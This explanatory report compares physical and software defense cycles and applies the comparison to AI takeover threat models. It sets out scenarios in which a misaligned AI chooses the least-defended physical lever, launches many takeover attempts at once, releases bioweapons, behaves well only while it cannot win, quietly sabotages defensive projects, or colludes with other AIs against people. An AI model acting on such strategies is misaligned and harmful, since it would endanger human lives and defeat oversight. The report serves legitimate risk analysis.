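# Defense cycle times in physical domains compared with software patch cycles

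## What a defense cycle is and why its length matters

A defense cycle is the time from recognizing a weakness or an attack to having protection or repair in place where people need it. In software, a programmer can write a correction, called a patch, and affected machines can download it within days. Replacing a large power transformer, building a chip factory, or developing and approving a vaccine can take months or years.

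The contrast matters in AI safety because an attacker could be a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would oppose. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an early illustration in which people ask a very capable machine to solve a math problem, and it converts the whole solar system, including the people who asked, into computing hardware to work out the answer. Such a goal is dangerous only if the system has some means of acting on it. In this report, a lever is any means of doing large-scale harm or gaining power, such as a pathogen or an attack on the electricity grid. If AI helps defenders repair software quickly but does little to help them repair physical things, the most dangerous levers may be physical.

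In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) give a reason why defense time would matter more against an uncontrolled AI than against a hostile state. Deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behavior to avoid punishment, and they doubt that an uncontrolled AI would do so. Without the threat of retaliation, defenders have to rely on prevention and repair, which both take time. The paper also describes defense planning in terms of two clocks, one for building defenses and one for the science that gives adversaries their options, and predicts that AI will put them out of step. In its examples, even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, and the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. But these are some of the slowest things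 any government builds, so they are weak evidence of how long defenses typically take to build.

### The stages of a cycle

Most defense cycles have six stages. People detect a problem, diagnose it, design a remedy, test the remedy and get it approved, produce it in quantity, and install it. The table shows what these stages involve for a software flaw, a wrecked transformer and a new disease.

| Stage | Software flaw | Wrecked transformer | New pathogen |
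|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A researcher or a monitoring tool finds the flaw | The power fails | Doctors notice an unusual illness |
| Diagnose | Programmers reproduce the fault | Engineers inspect the unit | Laboratories sequence the genome |
| Design | Programmers write the patch | Engineers draw up a unit to fit the site | Researchers choose what the vaccine should contain |
| Test and approve | The software's owners run tests and sign off the change | The factory tests the unit after building it | Volunteers take part in trials, and a regulator reviews the results |
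| Produce | A server copies a file | Workers wind, assemble and dry the unit | Plants make and bottle doses |
| Install | Users download the patch and restart | Crews haul the unit to the site and connect it | Clinics vaccinate people |

Diagnosis and design are mostly mental work in all three cases, as is much of detection. Testing is mixed, since a regulator's review is reading and judgment, but a trial has to wait for human bodies to respond. The cases differ most in production. Software hardly has a production stage, because another copy of a patch costs almost nothing, whereas a second transformer takes about as much copper, steel and labor as the first.

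Patching software takes more than thought, though. *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026), from the industry nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, contrasts a cloud team with good automation, which may patch in hours, with a team maintaining an old, manually installed application, which may need months. A factory may be unable to patch at all without halting production. The Alliance calls the delay between learning of a risk and reducing it "institutional lag". Much of that lag is spent waiting for a committee to approve the change or for the next scheduled shutdown, rather than on thinking or physical work. Better tools do not shorten this waiting unless the organization also changes its rules.

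Speeding up one stage can also just shift the delay to a later one. Anthropic, an AI company, had its model search important software for flaws. Its update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the hard part was now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them, and that some of the volunteers who maintain open-source programs had asked the company to slow down. When each stage has to wait for the one before, the stages form what project managers call the critical path, and their total length is the shortest time the job can take. Saving nine days on design shortens a two-week cycle by almost two-thirds, but a two-year cycle by only about 1%.

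### Hardening and restoration

A hardening cycle removes a weakness before anyone uses it. A restoration cycle replaces or repairs what an attack has damaged. Engineers who protect infrastructure against storms already work with much the same distinction. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hardening and Resiliency* (2010), a study of how energy companies on the Gulf Coast responded to the hurricanes of 2005 and 2008, hardening means physically changing equipment so that wind and water do less damage to it, and resiliency means recovering quickly from the damage that happens anyway. (Usage is not uniform. EPRI's *Electric Power System Resiliency*, a white paper from the electricity industry's research institute, puts both under "resiliency".)

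The usual comparison between software and the grid confuses hardening with restoration. A patch hardens software against attack, while a transformer's lead time, the wait between order and delivery, measures how long it takes to replace damaged equipment, which can be years.

Software has restoration cycles too. *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000) describes a computer as moving between three conditions: hardened, vulnerable and compromised. Restoring a compromised machine means removing the intruder, rebuilding the system and recovering the data, which is usually a much bigger job than installing the patch would have been. Physical hardening can take years. The Department of Energy gives the examples of building dikes and levees, and of upgrading wooden poles at utilities that have many thousands of them. Physical restoration can be faster than the lead time suggests, because some utilities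 buy or lease transformers and whole substations mounted on trailers. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to New Jersey, had to shut down during the 2005 hurricane season, and the next year it bought 12 mobile generators and seven transformers to prevent a repeat.

A fair comparison sets hardening against hardening and restoration against restoration, and measures both cycles between equivalent events. If the software cycle ends when the programmer finishes the patch, but the grid cycle ends when the new transformer carries current, the comparison leaves out the installation of the patch, which is often slow. Temporary measures also need equal treatment. A trailer-mounted transformer that restores a town's supply within days ends the emergency there, even if the permanent replacement is a year away. A software workaround that blocks an attack before the patch is ready serves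 a similar purpose. Some gap would probably remain after these corrections, because copying a file is much easier than building a machine, but its size will depend on the domain.

### Protection time against reaction time

How short does a cycle have to be? The security consultant Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, put forward a rule for computer networks that makes the answer depend on the strength of the protection. By the account Schwartau gave in Times Higher Education, it began on bar napkins in Warsaw, where he and a colleague had five hours to fill. Let *P* be the time for which a protection holds an attacker off, *D* the time the defender takes to detect the attack, and *R* the time the defender takes to react. The system is secure if

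*P* > *D* + *R*.

In a later article, Schwartau used a jewelry store as an example. One hammer blow breaks the plate glass window, so it gives no protection (*P* = 0). The alarm detects the break-in within about a second. Calling the police, checking the call and dispatching a car take 20 seconds each, and the drive takes one to four minutes. Careful robbers plan for the fastest response, which is two minutes. *D* + *R* is then 121 seconds, and because *P* is zero, the store is exposed for that whole time. The owner therefore needs to know how much a thief can carry off in two minutes.

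For networks, Schwartau also sets *P* at zero, arguing that nobody can say how long a firewall will hold against a new attack. This cautious assumption leaves speed as the only defense. Physical protections are often easier to rate. Bank vaults, for instance, come with an estimate of how long a cutting torch would take to get through. Under the rule, how fast a reaction must be depends on how long the barrier lasts. A two-year reaction is fast enough behind a barrier that lasts three years, but a two-minute reaction is too slow behind plate glass.

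The rule fits hardening better than restoration. Schwartau had in mind an intrusion in progress, which a quick reaction can cut short. Once an attack has destroyed something, *P* has to be reinterpreted, most naturally as the time people can manage without what they have lost. For example, a hypothetical hospital with six days of generator fuel can get through a five-day power cut but not a five-week one.

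### The exposure window

The exposure window is the period in which an attack is possible and the defense is not yet in place. Bruce Schneier (2000), in the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, wrote that the "window of exposure" in software closes only when users have installed the patch. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card numbers through a flaw whose patch had been available for a year and a half. Schneier treats the window as an area as well as a length of time, because the number of people able to exploit a flaw changes. At first only the discoverer can exploit it. The number rises when the flaw becomes public, and rises sharply when somebody releases a tool that automates the attack. The risk shrinks after the patch comes out but never disappears, because some people do not install it.

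The window and the defense cycle can start at different times. The window opens when attackers become able to strike, and the cycle begins when defenders recognize the weakness. If defenders recognize the weakness *h* days before attackers can strike, and their cycle takes *C* days, the window lasts *C* − *h* days, or never opens if *h* is at least *C*. If attackers can strike first, *h* is negative and the window is longer than the cycle.

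Some invented numbers show how much the length of the cycle can matter. Let both sides learn of a weakness on the same day, and let the chance of a successful attack be 1 in 500 on each day that the window stays open. The chance of at least one success during the window is

1 − (1 − 1/500)^*C*.

The risk is about 2 percent for a 10-day cycle and about 77 percent for a two-year cycle, or 730 days. If an early-warning system gives defenders a month's notice, the 10-day cycle ends 20 days before anyone can attack, and the risk disappears. The two-year cycle still leaves a window of 700 days, so the risk only falls to 75 percent.

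But a long cycle does not by itself make a domain the most dangerous one. By the same arithmetic, the two-year case would be as safe as the 10-day case if a successful attack were 73 times less likely on any given day, or about 1 in 36,500. Whether physical attacks are that much harder depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how costly and difficult a successful attack is compared with a successful defense. A constant daily chance of a successful attack is also a poor model of an attacker that plans. If an attacker can prepare in secret and strike only when it is nearly sure of success, Schwartau's inequality applies again, and the outcome depends on whether the defenders finish before the attack.

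### Learning from failure

The example involved a single weakness. Over many weaknesses and failures, societies usually become safer by trial and error, and the length of the cycle affects whether they can. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) examined how the United States handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and two threats to the atmosphere. It concluded that trial and error works well when the effects of an error are bearable and when clear feedback about it arrives fairly soon. Feedback protects nobody until someone acts on it, so for defense the second condition has to cover the whole cycle, with the remedy in place before the next failure.

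If a blow lands every six months, defenders with a 10-day cycle can apply the lesson of each one long before the next. With a two-year cycle, three more blows land before the first remedy is ready, and each hits a society that has not yet replaced what it lost in the earlier ones. A loss that people can bear once may be too much the fourth time, so a failure of the second condition can cause the first to fail as well.

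Slow learning can still succeed if each error does limited harm. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to emerge. Morone and Woodhouse had expected trial and error to do badly with pesticides, but found that such delays slowed the learning without stopping it. Nuclear regulators could not take that approach, because a single bad accident might have been intolerable. They assumed that designers and operators would make mistakes and required reactors that could withstand them, with wide safety margins, backup systems and, in the early plants, a containment building meant to hold whatever escaped. When feedback comes too late, Morone and Woodhouse suggest trying several remedies at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium.

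These were all cases of unintended harm, and the book expressly excludes harm that people do to one another on purpose. Unlike a pesticide, a deliberate attacker can choose when to strike, either attacking again during repairs or waiting until a single attack will be enough. Bostrom distinguishes endurable disasters, from which people can recover, from terminal ones, and argues that a terminal disaster on a global scale leaves no opportunity to learn from errors. A fast restoration cycle is useless against an attack that causes such a disaster, so defenders can rely only on the hardening they finished beforehand.

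## The view that the worst dangers lie where defense is slow

If defenders can rely only on the hardening they finished before an attack, it matters which hardening is likely to be unfinished. One view is that it will mostly be physical. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI speeds up thought much more than it speeds up physical work and waiting.
2. Defending software is mostly thought, so AI shortens that defense cycle a great deal.
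3. Defending physical things is mostly physical work and waiting, so AI shortens that cycle only a little.
4. An attacker with several levers to choose from uses the one that people have defended least.
5. Therefore, as AI improves, the gravest levers open to a misaligned AI are physical ones.

This report reconstructs the view from writers who support parts of it. They have mostly argued about a single domain or about very capable AI in general.

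### Thought, work and waiting

The first three premises rest on simple arithmetic. Suppose that a defense cycle contains *T* days of thought and *W* days of physical work and waiting, and that AI does the thinking *k* times faster. The cycle then takes

*T*/*k* + *W*

days. However large *k* becomes, the cycle cannot be shorter than *W*. Take an invented software cycle with 12 days of thought and 2 of installation, and a physical cycle with 60 days of thought and 670 of everything else. If AI thinks 10 times faster, the software cycle drops from 14 days to 3.2, and the physical cycle from 730 days to 676. AI saves more days in the physical case, but it hardly changes the risk there. If the chance of a successful attack is again 1 in 500 per day, the risk during the software cycle falls from 2.8 percent to 0.6 percent, and during the physical cycle only from 77 percent to 74 percent.

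People who disagree about much else in AI accept that the physical world limits how much AI can speed things up. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines AI systems that work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, but adds that the response time of the physical world may hold them back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every capacity, to cause human extinction. Its essay *The Problem* (2025) says such AI would be at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, but accepts that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster. Similarly, the essay says, a much faster car does not speed up grocery shopping by the same factor, because the traffic and the time in the store remain.

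MIRI does not conclude that a hostile superintelligence would be slow. It expects a fast thinker to get by with fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do because each test costs them so much. It also expects a superintelligence to favor tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can build and attack far faster than anything on a human scale. If that is right, the attacker's advantage goes beyond thinking speed. It can choose a fast lever, whereas defenders have to protect human bodies and power grids at whatever pace these allow. (Whether an AI could really avoid slow physical work is a separate dispute.)

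Institutions also delay defense. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress will force societies to meet large challenges much faster than their institutions normally work, without time for slow trial and error. But this warning applies to software as well as to physical domains.

The fourth premise, about the attacker's choice, matters because one weak point can outweigh several strong ones. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work. Suppose four of five independent attempts each have a 1 percent chance of success and the fifth has a 50 percent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 52 percent. Halving the chance of success for each of the first four lowers the total only to 51 percent, while halving it for the fifth lowers the total to 28 percent. AI could therefore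 make software much safer and leave the overall danger almost unchanged.

Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone, because a domain with a long defense cycle can still be safe if a strong barrier protects it. The argument also has to assume that physical domains lack strong existing protection and that an attacker can use a physical means of attack before defenders can respond, and neither assumption is obvious.

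### Biology and computer security

Amodei worries more about biological attacks than about cyberattacks, partly because of timing. A pathogen spreads by itself, but people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across a large population. Much of the harm happens first unless they do this extremely quickly, which is rare. Amodei sees at least some hope that, with enough investment, cyberdefense could keep up with AI-led attacks or even get ahead of them.

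Amodei also worries more about biology because he thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people. That reason would hold even if the two defense cycles were equally long, so his ranking only partly supports the argument. His hope for computer security is also modest, since he writes elsewhere in the same essay that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world.

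Amodei makes the comparison while discussing human misuse, in a part of the essay that starts by assuming AI systems do what people want. He fears that AI could give a malicious person of average ability the skill of an expert virologist. Applying the argument to a misaligned AI requires a reason for the AI to attack. MIRI argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no rivals, which makes people an obstacle. That gives an AI a motive to gain power, but not necessarily to start a pandemic, because an AI that still depended on people to run its power stations would harm itself by killing them.

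The AI would also need some way to act in the physical world. Amodei answers that it could take control of existing robots or help build new ones, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. He also argues that even if only a small fraction of AI systems were misaligned, they might exploit "offense-dominant technologies", in which attacking is easier than defending, and well-behaved systems might then fail to stop them. The passage does not mention biology, but Amodei's account of pathogens fits this description.

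The argument is in some respects stronger when the attacker is an AI rather than a person. Amodei concedes that many violent people would lack the patience for a project lasting months, and that the risk of infecting themselves might deter them. An AI cannot be infected, and there is no reason to expect it to lose patience. While the response to an outbreak remains slow, Amodei wants to rely mainly on prevention, starting with training AI models to refuse to help make biological weapons. In a misaligned model, that training may have failed. Separate filters on the model's output and checks by companies that make DNA to order would still be useful, but if these also failed, only the slow response would be left.

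### Why pandemic defenses may have to come first

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, probably gives the clearest example of a defense cycle that faster thinking cannot shorten much. Esvelt was writing about human attackers, but the timing does not depend on who attacks. Researchers can already design a newer, genetic vaccine within 24 hours of sequencing a pathogen's genome, but testing, approving, manufacturing and especially distributing it take longer than the virus takes to spread. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would therefore shorten the cycle by at most a day.

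American and international plans aim to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a pathogen. Esvelt compares this with the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, which scientists in South Africa sequenced in November 2021. By the estimates he cites, omicron had infected a quarter of people in the United States and up to half of those in Europe 100 days later. Omicron was unusually contagious, so defenders would have longer to respond to many other pathogens. But it started as a natural outbreak, and Esvelt expects a deliberate release in several places to spread considerably faster.

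A faster response can help a great deal or not at all. In another invented example, an epidemic begins with 100 known cases and doubles every three days. At that rate it would reach the whole world in about 79 days, so a vaccine that arrived on day 80 would help no more than one that arrived on day 100. But a vaccine that arrived on day 40 instead of day 50 would come when there were about 1 million cases instead of about 10 million. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another. Still, in a fast epidemic, shortening the cycle helps only if the vaccine arrives before most people have caught the disease.

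Esvelt concludes that the only reliable defense is to prevent infection, with equipment that is ready before the outbreak. The main proposals are highly protective respirators for essential workers and germicidal lights in buildings. A capable attacker might also find a way around medicines, whereas a respirator that filters out all particles works even if no one knows which pathogen is in the air.

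This supports the premise that physical defense is slow, but not the conclusion that the danger must remain. Esvelt thinks such protections could make countries nearly immune to pandemic attacks, at a small fraction of what they spend on defense. He wants governments to delay the spread of dangerous knowledge while they build them. But building them is also a physical hardening cycle. In 2022 nobody had developed the respirators Esvelt had in mind, and workers would have to install the lights building by building.

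Advocates of provably safe systems face a similar difficulty. They want software and machines that are mathematically proven not to fail in certain ways, because they expect powerful AI to find the flaws in anything else. They also expect AI to write most of the proofs. Even someone who accepts all this can worry that organizations will be slow to change how they work and that existing infrastructure, especially physical infrastructure, will take a long time to upgrade. At least one advocate suspects that the big changes will not begin until AI has caused disasters, which would be acceptable only if people could recover from the first ones.

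### One attempt at alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity will get one attempt at aligning an AI able to overpower it. They divide AI development into a Before and an After. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI in the Before period can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, while an AI in the After period could kill everyone if it tried.

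Researchers can run safe tests only in the Before period, but an AI's alignment has to hold in the After period. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with letting a co-worker play dictator of a small town to test whether he would be a trustworthy dictator of the whole country. He knows the townspeople can throw him out, so his good behavior proves little. An AI with no realistic chance of taking over likewise has reason to behave well whatever its goals are. If its alignment fails in the After period, nobody survives to correct the mistake.

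*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929, to answer the common objection that AI will improve gradually, so people will have time to learn. France left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In the terms of Schwartau's rule, they wrongly believed that *P* was greater than *D* + *R*. The invasion was gradual in the sense that one battalion followed another, but France could not rebuild its fortifications in between.

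Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a software failure on the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982, controllers on Earth sent the lander an update to help preserve its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no more updates. Software is quick to repair only while the means of delivering the repair still works. Otherwise somebody has to go to the machine, which was impossible for a lander on Mars.

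Slow physical defense would strengthen the single-attempt argument in two ways. The After period would start sooner, because an AI needs less ability to overpower people who have left a serious weakness open. Near misses would also be less useful, since people might learn of a weakness from one and still be unable to fix it before the next attack.

However, the length of the defense cycle hardly matters against the kind of superintelligence that MIRI describes, which does two centuries of research in a week and would presumably get past any defense people could build. Defense cycles matter most for AI systems that could do grave harm but that good defenses could still stop.

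A critic in the LessWrong discussion expects plenty of warning before any AI could take over. Developers keep releasing more capable models and giving them longer tasks, so misaligned behavior should cause larger and larger failures first. If people still got it wrong, they would have done so despite many chances to get it right. Others reply that nobody can really test a method for catching treacherous AI until there is an AI capable of taking over.

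Slow physical defense weakens the critic's case less than it might seem to, because developers can retrain or withdraw a misbehaving model without waiting for new equipment such as an electrical transformer. They can therefore learn about alignment quickly even if physical defenses improve slowly. But if the model's failure has exposed a physical weakness, correcting the model leaves that weakness open to the next misaligned model, perhaps from another developer.

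### Where the argument could fail

Lawfare, in a review of the book, lists whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. The argument from slow defense is a partial answer, and it depends on several questions of fact:

- Is software defense really mostly thought? If approval and installation take up most of the cycle, AI will shorten it less than the argument assumes, and some software may be as slow to defend as machinery.
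- How much of a physical defense cycle is unavoidable physical work? Some of the wait for a transformer or a vaccine may be queues and paperwork, and AI may be able to speed up parts of the physical work as well.
- Does the attacker have to wait too? A misaligned AI that needs laboratories, factories or human helpers may face many of the same delays as the defenders.
- Are the domains that are slow to repair also the least defended? Stockpiles and permanent protections could make a slow cycle tolerable, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that physical defenses can keep up.
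- Would using the least defended lever do enough damage? A long blackout would be terrible, but people might recover from it, whereas an attack through a better-defended lever might be one from which they could not.

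## The view that physical defenses can keep up, and the main replies

Vitalik Buterin made the case for physical defense in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025 as their best guess at the effects of superhuman AI. In the darker of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. By mid-2030 people have become an obstacle, and it kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

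### The second-strongest AI

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's fast pace for the sake of argument, though he expects slower progress. He objects that only the attacker gets stronger in the scenario. Medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029, yet a year later people face a pandemic with roughly the defenses of 2025. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

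The argument from slow defense depends on the premise that AI can do little to shorten *W*, the physical work and waiting. Buterin replies that nobody can shorten *W* for the attacker alone, because robots that build factories quickly can also quickly install the lamps defenders need. If physical work stays slow, a misaligned AI needs many years to build an economy that runs without people, and defenders can use those years too.

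The reply works best against an AI that must be able to replace humanity before attacking it. A pathogen attack does not require factories, so an AI that was reckless, or that wanted only to cripple its opponents, could strike while lamps were still slow to install. Amodei's worry that disease spreads faster than the response would then fully apply.

### How the layers multiply

Buterin proposes three layers of defense against airborne disease. Filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light would clean the air. Automatic tests would tell people within hours that they were infected, and would also pick up unfamiliar viruses in the environment. Better ways of strengthening the immune system would then protect people who were exposed anyway. He suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission 4-fold, prompt quarantine 3-fold and even a crude boost to immunity in the airways 1.5-fold.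 Multiplied together, these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18,

which is near the top of the 10- to 20-fold cut that he claims for the whole package. The individual factors are rough illustrations, not measurements.

Buterin says that the package would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. An outbreak shrinks once the reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, falls below 1. For measles it is usually put at 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would lower it to between 0.67 and 1, but a 10-fold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would keep spreading among people without immunity. The claim about measles therefore holds only near the top of Buterin's range. Pandemic influenza, at about 2, would be much easier to stop, and cleaner air alone would do it if the 4-fold figure is right.

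Multiplying the factors also assumes that every layer is present wherever people might infect one another. Suppose instead that a layer with factor *f* covers only a share *c* of those occasions. The fraction of infections that it lets through is then

1 − *c*(1 − 1/*f*).

The table applies this to all three layers for a disease with a reproduction number of 12 and an outbreak that starts with 100 cases. It assumes that gaps in one layer are unrelated to gaps in the others.

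| Coverage of each layer | Combined cut | New infections per case | New cases in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1-fold | 12 | 25 million |
| 50 percent | 2.9-fold | 4.2 | 126,000 |
| 90 percent | 11-fold | 1.1 | 155 |
| 100 percent | 18-fold | 0.67 | 13 |

At half coverage, most of the 18-fold reduction disappears. The reduction is even smaller if the gaps coincide, which seems likely because an owner who never paid for filters has probably not paid for sensors either. If half of the occasions have all three layers and half have none, the reduction is only 1.9-fold and the fifth round produces about a million cases. The number of buildings equipped may therefore matter more than the quality of the equipment.

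Layers that fail to stop an outbreak can still slow it. At 90 percent coverage, the disease continues to spread, but slowly enough that vaccine makers would have months to work. In terms of Schwartau's rule, the layers lengthen *P*, the time the protection holds, which makes a slow reaction tolerable.

Buterin concedes that these layers would not stop some of the threats in *AI 2027*, such as mosquito-sized drones and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules). He doubts that either could give an attacker a sudden and complete victory. He doesn't expect a clean victory for people either, since an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever they did. He argues that defenses need only give an attack a high probability of at least partly failing, because an AI that already held a powerful position would then have a good reason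 not to try.

Generous and colleagues doubted that the threat of punishment would influence an uncontrolled AI. Buterin's kind of deterrence requires less, because the AI only has to estimate its own chances of success. It still fails if the AI estimates them badly or has little to lose.

The layers also depend on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and they cannot all be controlled by the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody prepares. The second condition makes physical defense depend on software defense, because an attacker who hacks a sensor network could switch it off. Buterin expects software to favor defenders in the end, with developers using AI to find flaws in their code before release. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than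 the usual view among computer security experts.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin had been arguing for this kind of defense since *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), which called the approach "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and "differential", meaning that people should speed up some technologies more than others. The approach favors technologies that make defending easier than attacking and that work without a central authority everyone has to trust. Buterin gives Switzerland as an example of a world that favors defense. Its mountains make it hard to invade, which he thinks helps to explain how it can leave so much power to its cantons. A classroom air filter also fits the approach, because it protects whoever is in the room, is nearly useless as a weapon, and doesn't require anyone to trust a distant operator.

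In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains what goes wrong when people drop one part of the idea. Spreading technology widely without favoring defense leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody seizing permanent power as the protector. Centrally controlled defense is dangerous because the center may be the source of the threat. Trying to hold technology back gives up the benefits of growth and rewards whoever cheats. The danger of central control is the most relevant to misaligned AI, because an AI could take over a country's defenses by capturing the one system that commands them. In the later essay, Buterin therefore wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down all the wolves.

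*d/acc* also imagines a pandemic in 2042. Scientists sequence the virus, and by the next day a software update lets people's pocket air testers recognize it. Instructions for making a vaccine should follow within weeks. But the outbreak is over in two months, mainly because the air is already well filtered and about 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The testers were made and the filters installed years earlier, so defenders only had to send out the software update during the emergency. Buterin's scenario in effect turns part of a physical defense cycle into a software cycle, but it requires buying the hardware before anyone knows what it will be needed for.

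The objection Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be enough time for this. Critics in AI safety told him that his plans would suit a world with half a century to prepare. They said that if AI reaches human level in three years and superintelligence three years later, people also have to slow down the dangerous technology. In reply, he suggested making people legally liable for AI harms, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do catastrophic damage. This would give those owners a reason to secure their equipment in advance.

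Buterin is the best-known advocate of fast defense, but he does not rely on speed alone. If liability was too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission every week. He calls both liability and the cut in computing power stopgaps, because whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

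### Institutions set the pace

Buterin borrows the assumption that AI could remake the physical world in a few years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but argue that how quickly people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were also transformative, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

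The new essay sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new ability and its effects. Kapoor and colleagues think many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously tend to defend existing institutions as they are. The "missing quadrant" is the group that takes both seriously.

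Medicine is the main example for Kapoor and colleagues. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Skeptics answer that regulation and the risks to patients make clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds the drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but they also ask what prevents more testing by computer simulation and how regulators could work differently.

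The same reasoning applies to *W*. In the earlier example of a two-year physical cycle, AI that thinks 10 times faster saves only 54 days. If 300 of the other days are spent on approvals and in queues, changing the rules could save several times as much. Part of the apparent physical delay would then come from rules people chose, often for good reasons such as the safety of volunteers.

Kapoor and colleagues also want a broad set of defenses, of which aligning AI is only one. They say that resilience, broadly the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected of these and must become central. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly says that there are detailed plans for building and aligning AI but little discussion of preparing society for it.

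An emphasis on institutions can also support pessimism. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that society has lost its ability to absorb technological shocks consistently, and that people find destructive uses for an invention more easily than constructive ones because destroying is easier than building. If they are right, slow institutions are a reason to expect defenses to arrive late. Bottlenecks that slow the ordinary adoption of AI may also slow defenders more than attackers, because hospitals, for example, have to approve an AI before they use it, but an AI can attack them without their approval.

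### Whether defenders can trust their own AI

A third view is that the speed of repair does not decide the outcome. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts much of Buterin's case. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, including bioweapons, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could install the countermeasures quickly enough. But he doubts that such a rival would exist. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. The scenario does not describe what happens to rival companies in that ending, but Kokotajlo imagines the leading AIs absorbing or crushing them. The AI systems that people ask for protection would then be the attackers or work for the attackers.

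Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point about the defensive technology. If the best AIs all belong to one misaligned coalition, they can fail to invent something that would block their takeover, or supply a poor version of it. More companies might not help much, because even hundreds of developers would train their models with similar methods on similar data, so the models might go wrong in similar ways.

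Tom Davidson, another participant, suggests a way to check whether an AI is holding back like this. The company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the experts think of something excellent that the AI left out, that is evidence of bad faith, and the company can train the AI not to do it again. Kokotajlo replies that many people worry that AI companies are gaining unaccountable power, and outside experts could easily list reforms that OpenAI has not made, but there is no general agreement that the omissions prove anything. Similarly, a misaligned AI could run plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it.

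Lukas Finnveden objects that a company has far more influence over its own AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. He thinks it would have a substantial effect if everyone at the company wanted the defenses built. Kokotajlo grants this, but says he was imagining leaders who trusted their AI and worried about competitors, terrorists and China instead. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether leaders would be suspicious enough to look, rather than how fast defenses such as filters can be installed.

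Demski's objection is stronger for some defenses than for others. People can measure how many particles a filter removes without trusting whoever designed it, and a misaligned AI in 2028 cannot have sabotaged the design of equipment already in use in 2025. A new vaccine, or a sensor that depends on AI-written software, is harder to check. Even simple equipment needs political support, though, and an AI that advises the government could block funding for the filter program.

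Finnveden expects that several misaligned AIs would cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replies that any one of them could betray the rest to people, who can offer it a deal backed by courts and laws. Finnveden supports trying such deals, but he doubts that people would credibly offer enough and thinks they might be unable to tell which AI was being honest.

Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked in the same discussion why defensive AI so often doesn't exist when people need it. Some chatbot users had developed delusions that their conversations with AI seemed to feed, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. He added that even COVID-19 had not led governments to shut down the laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in early defenses.

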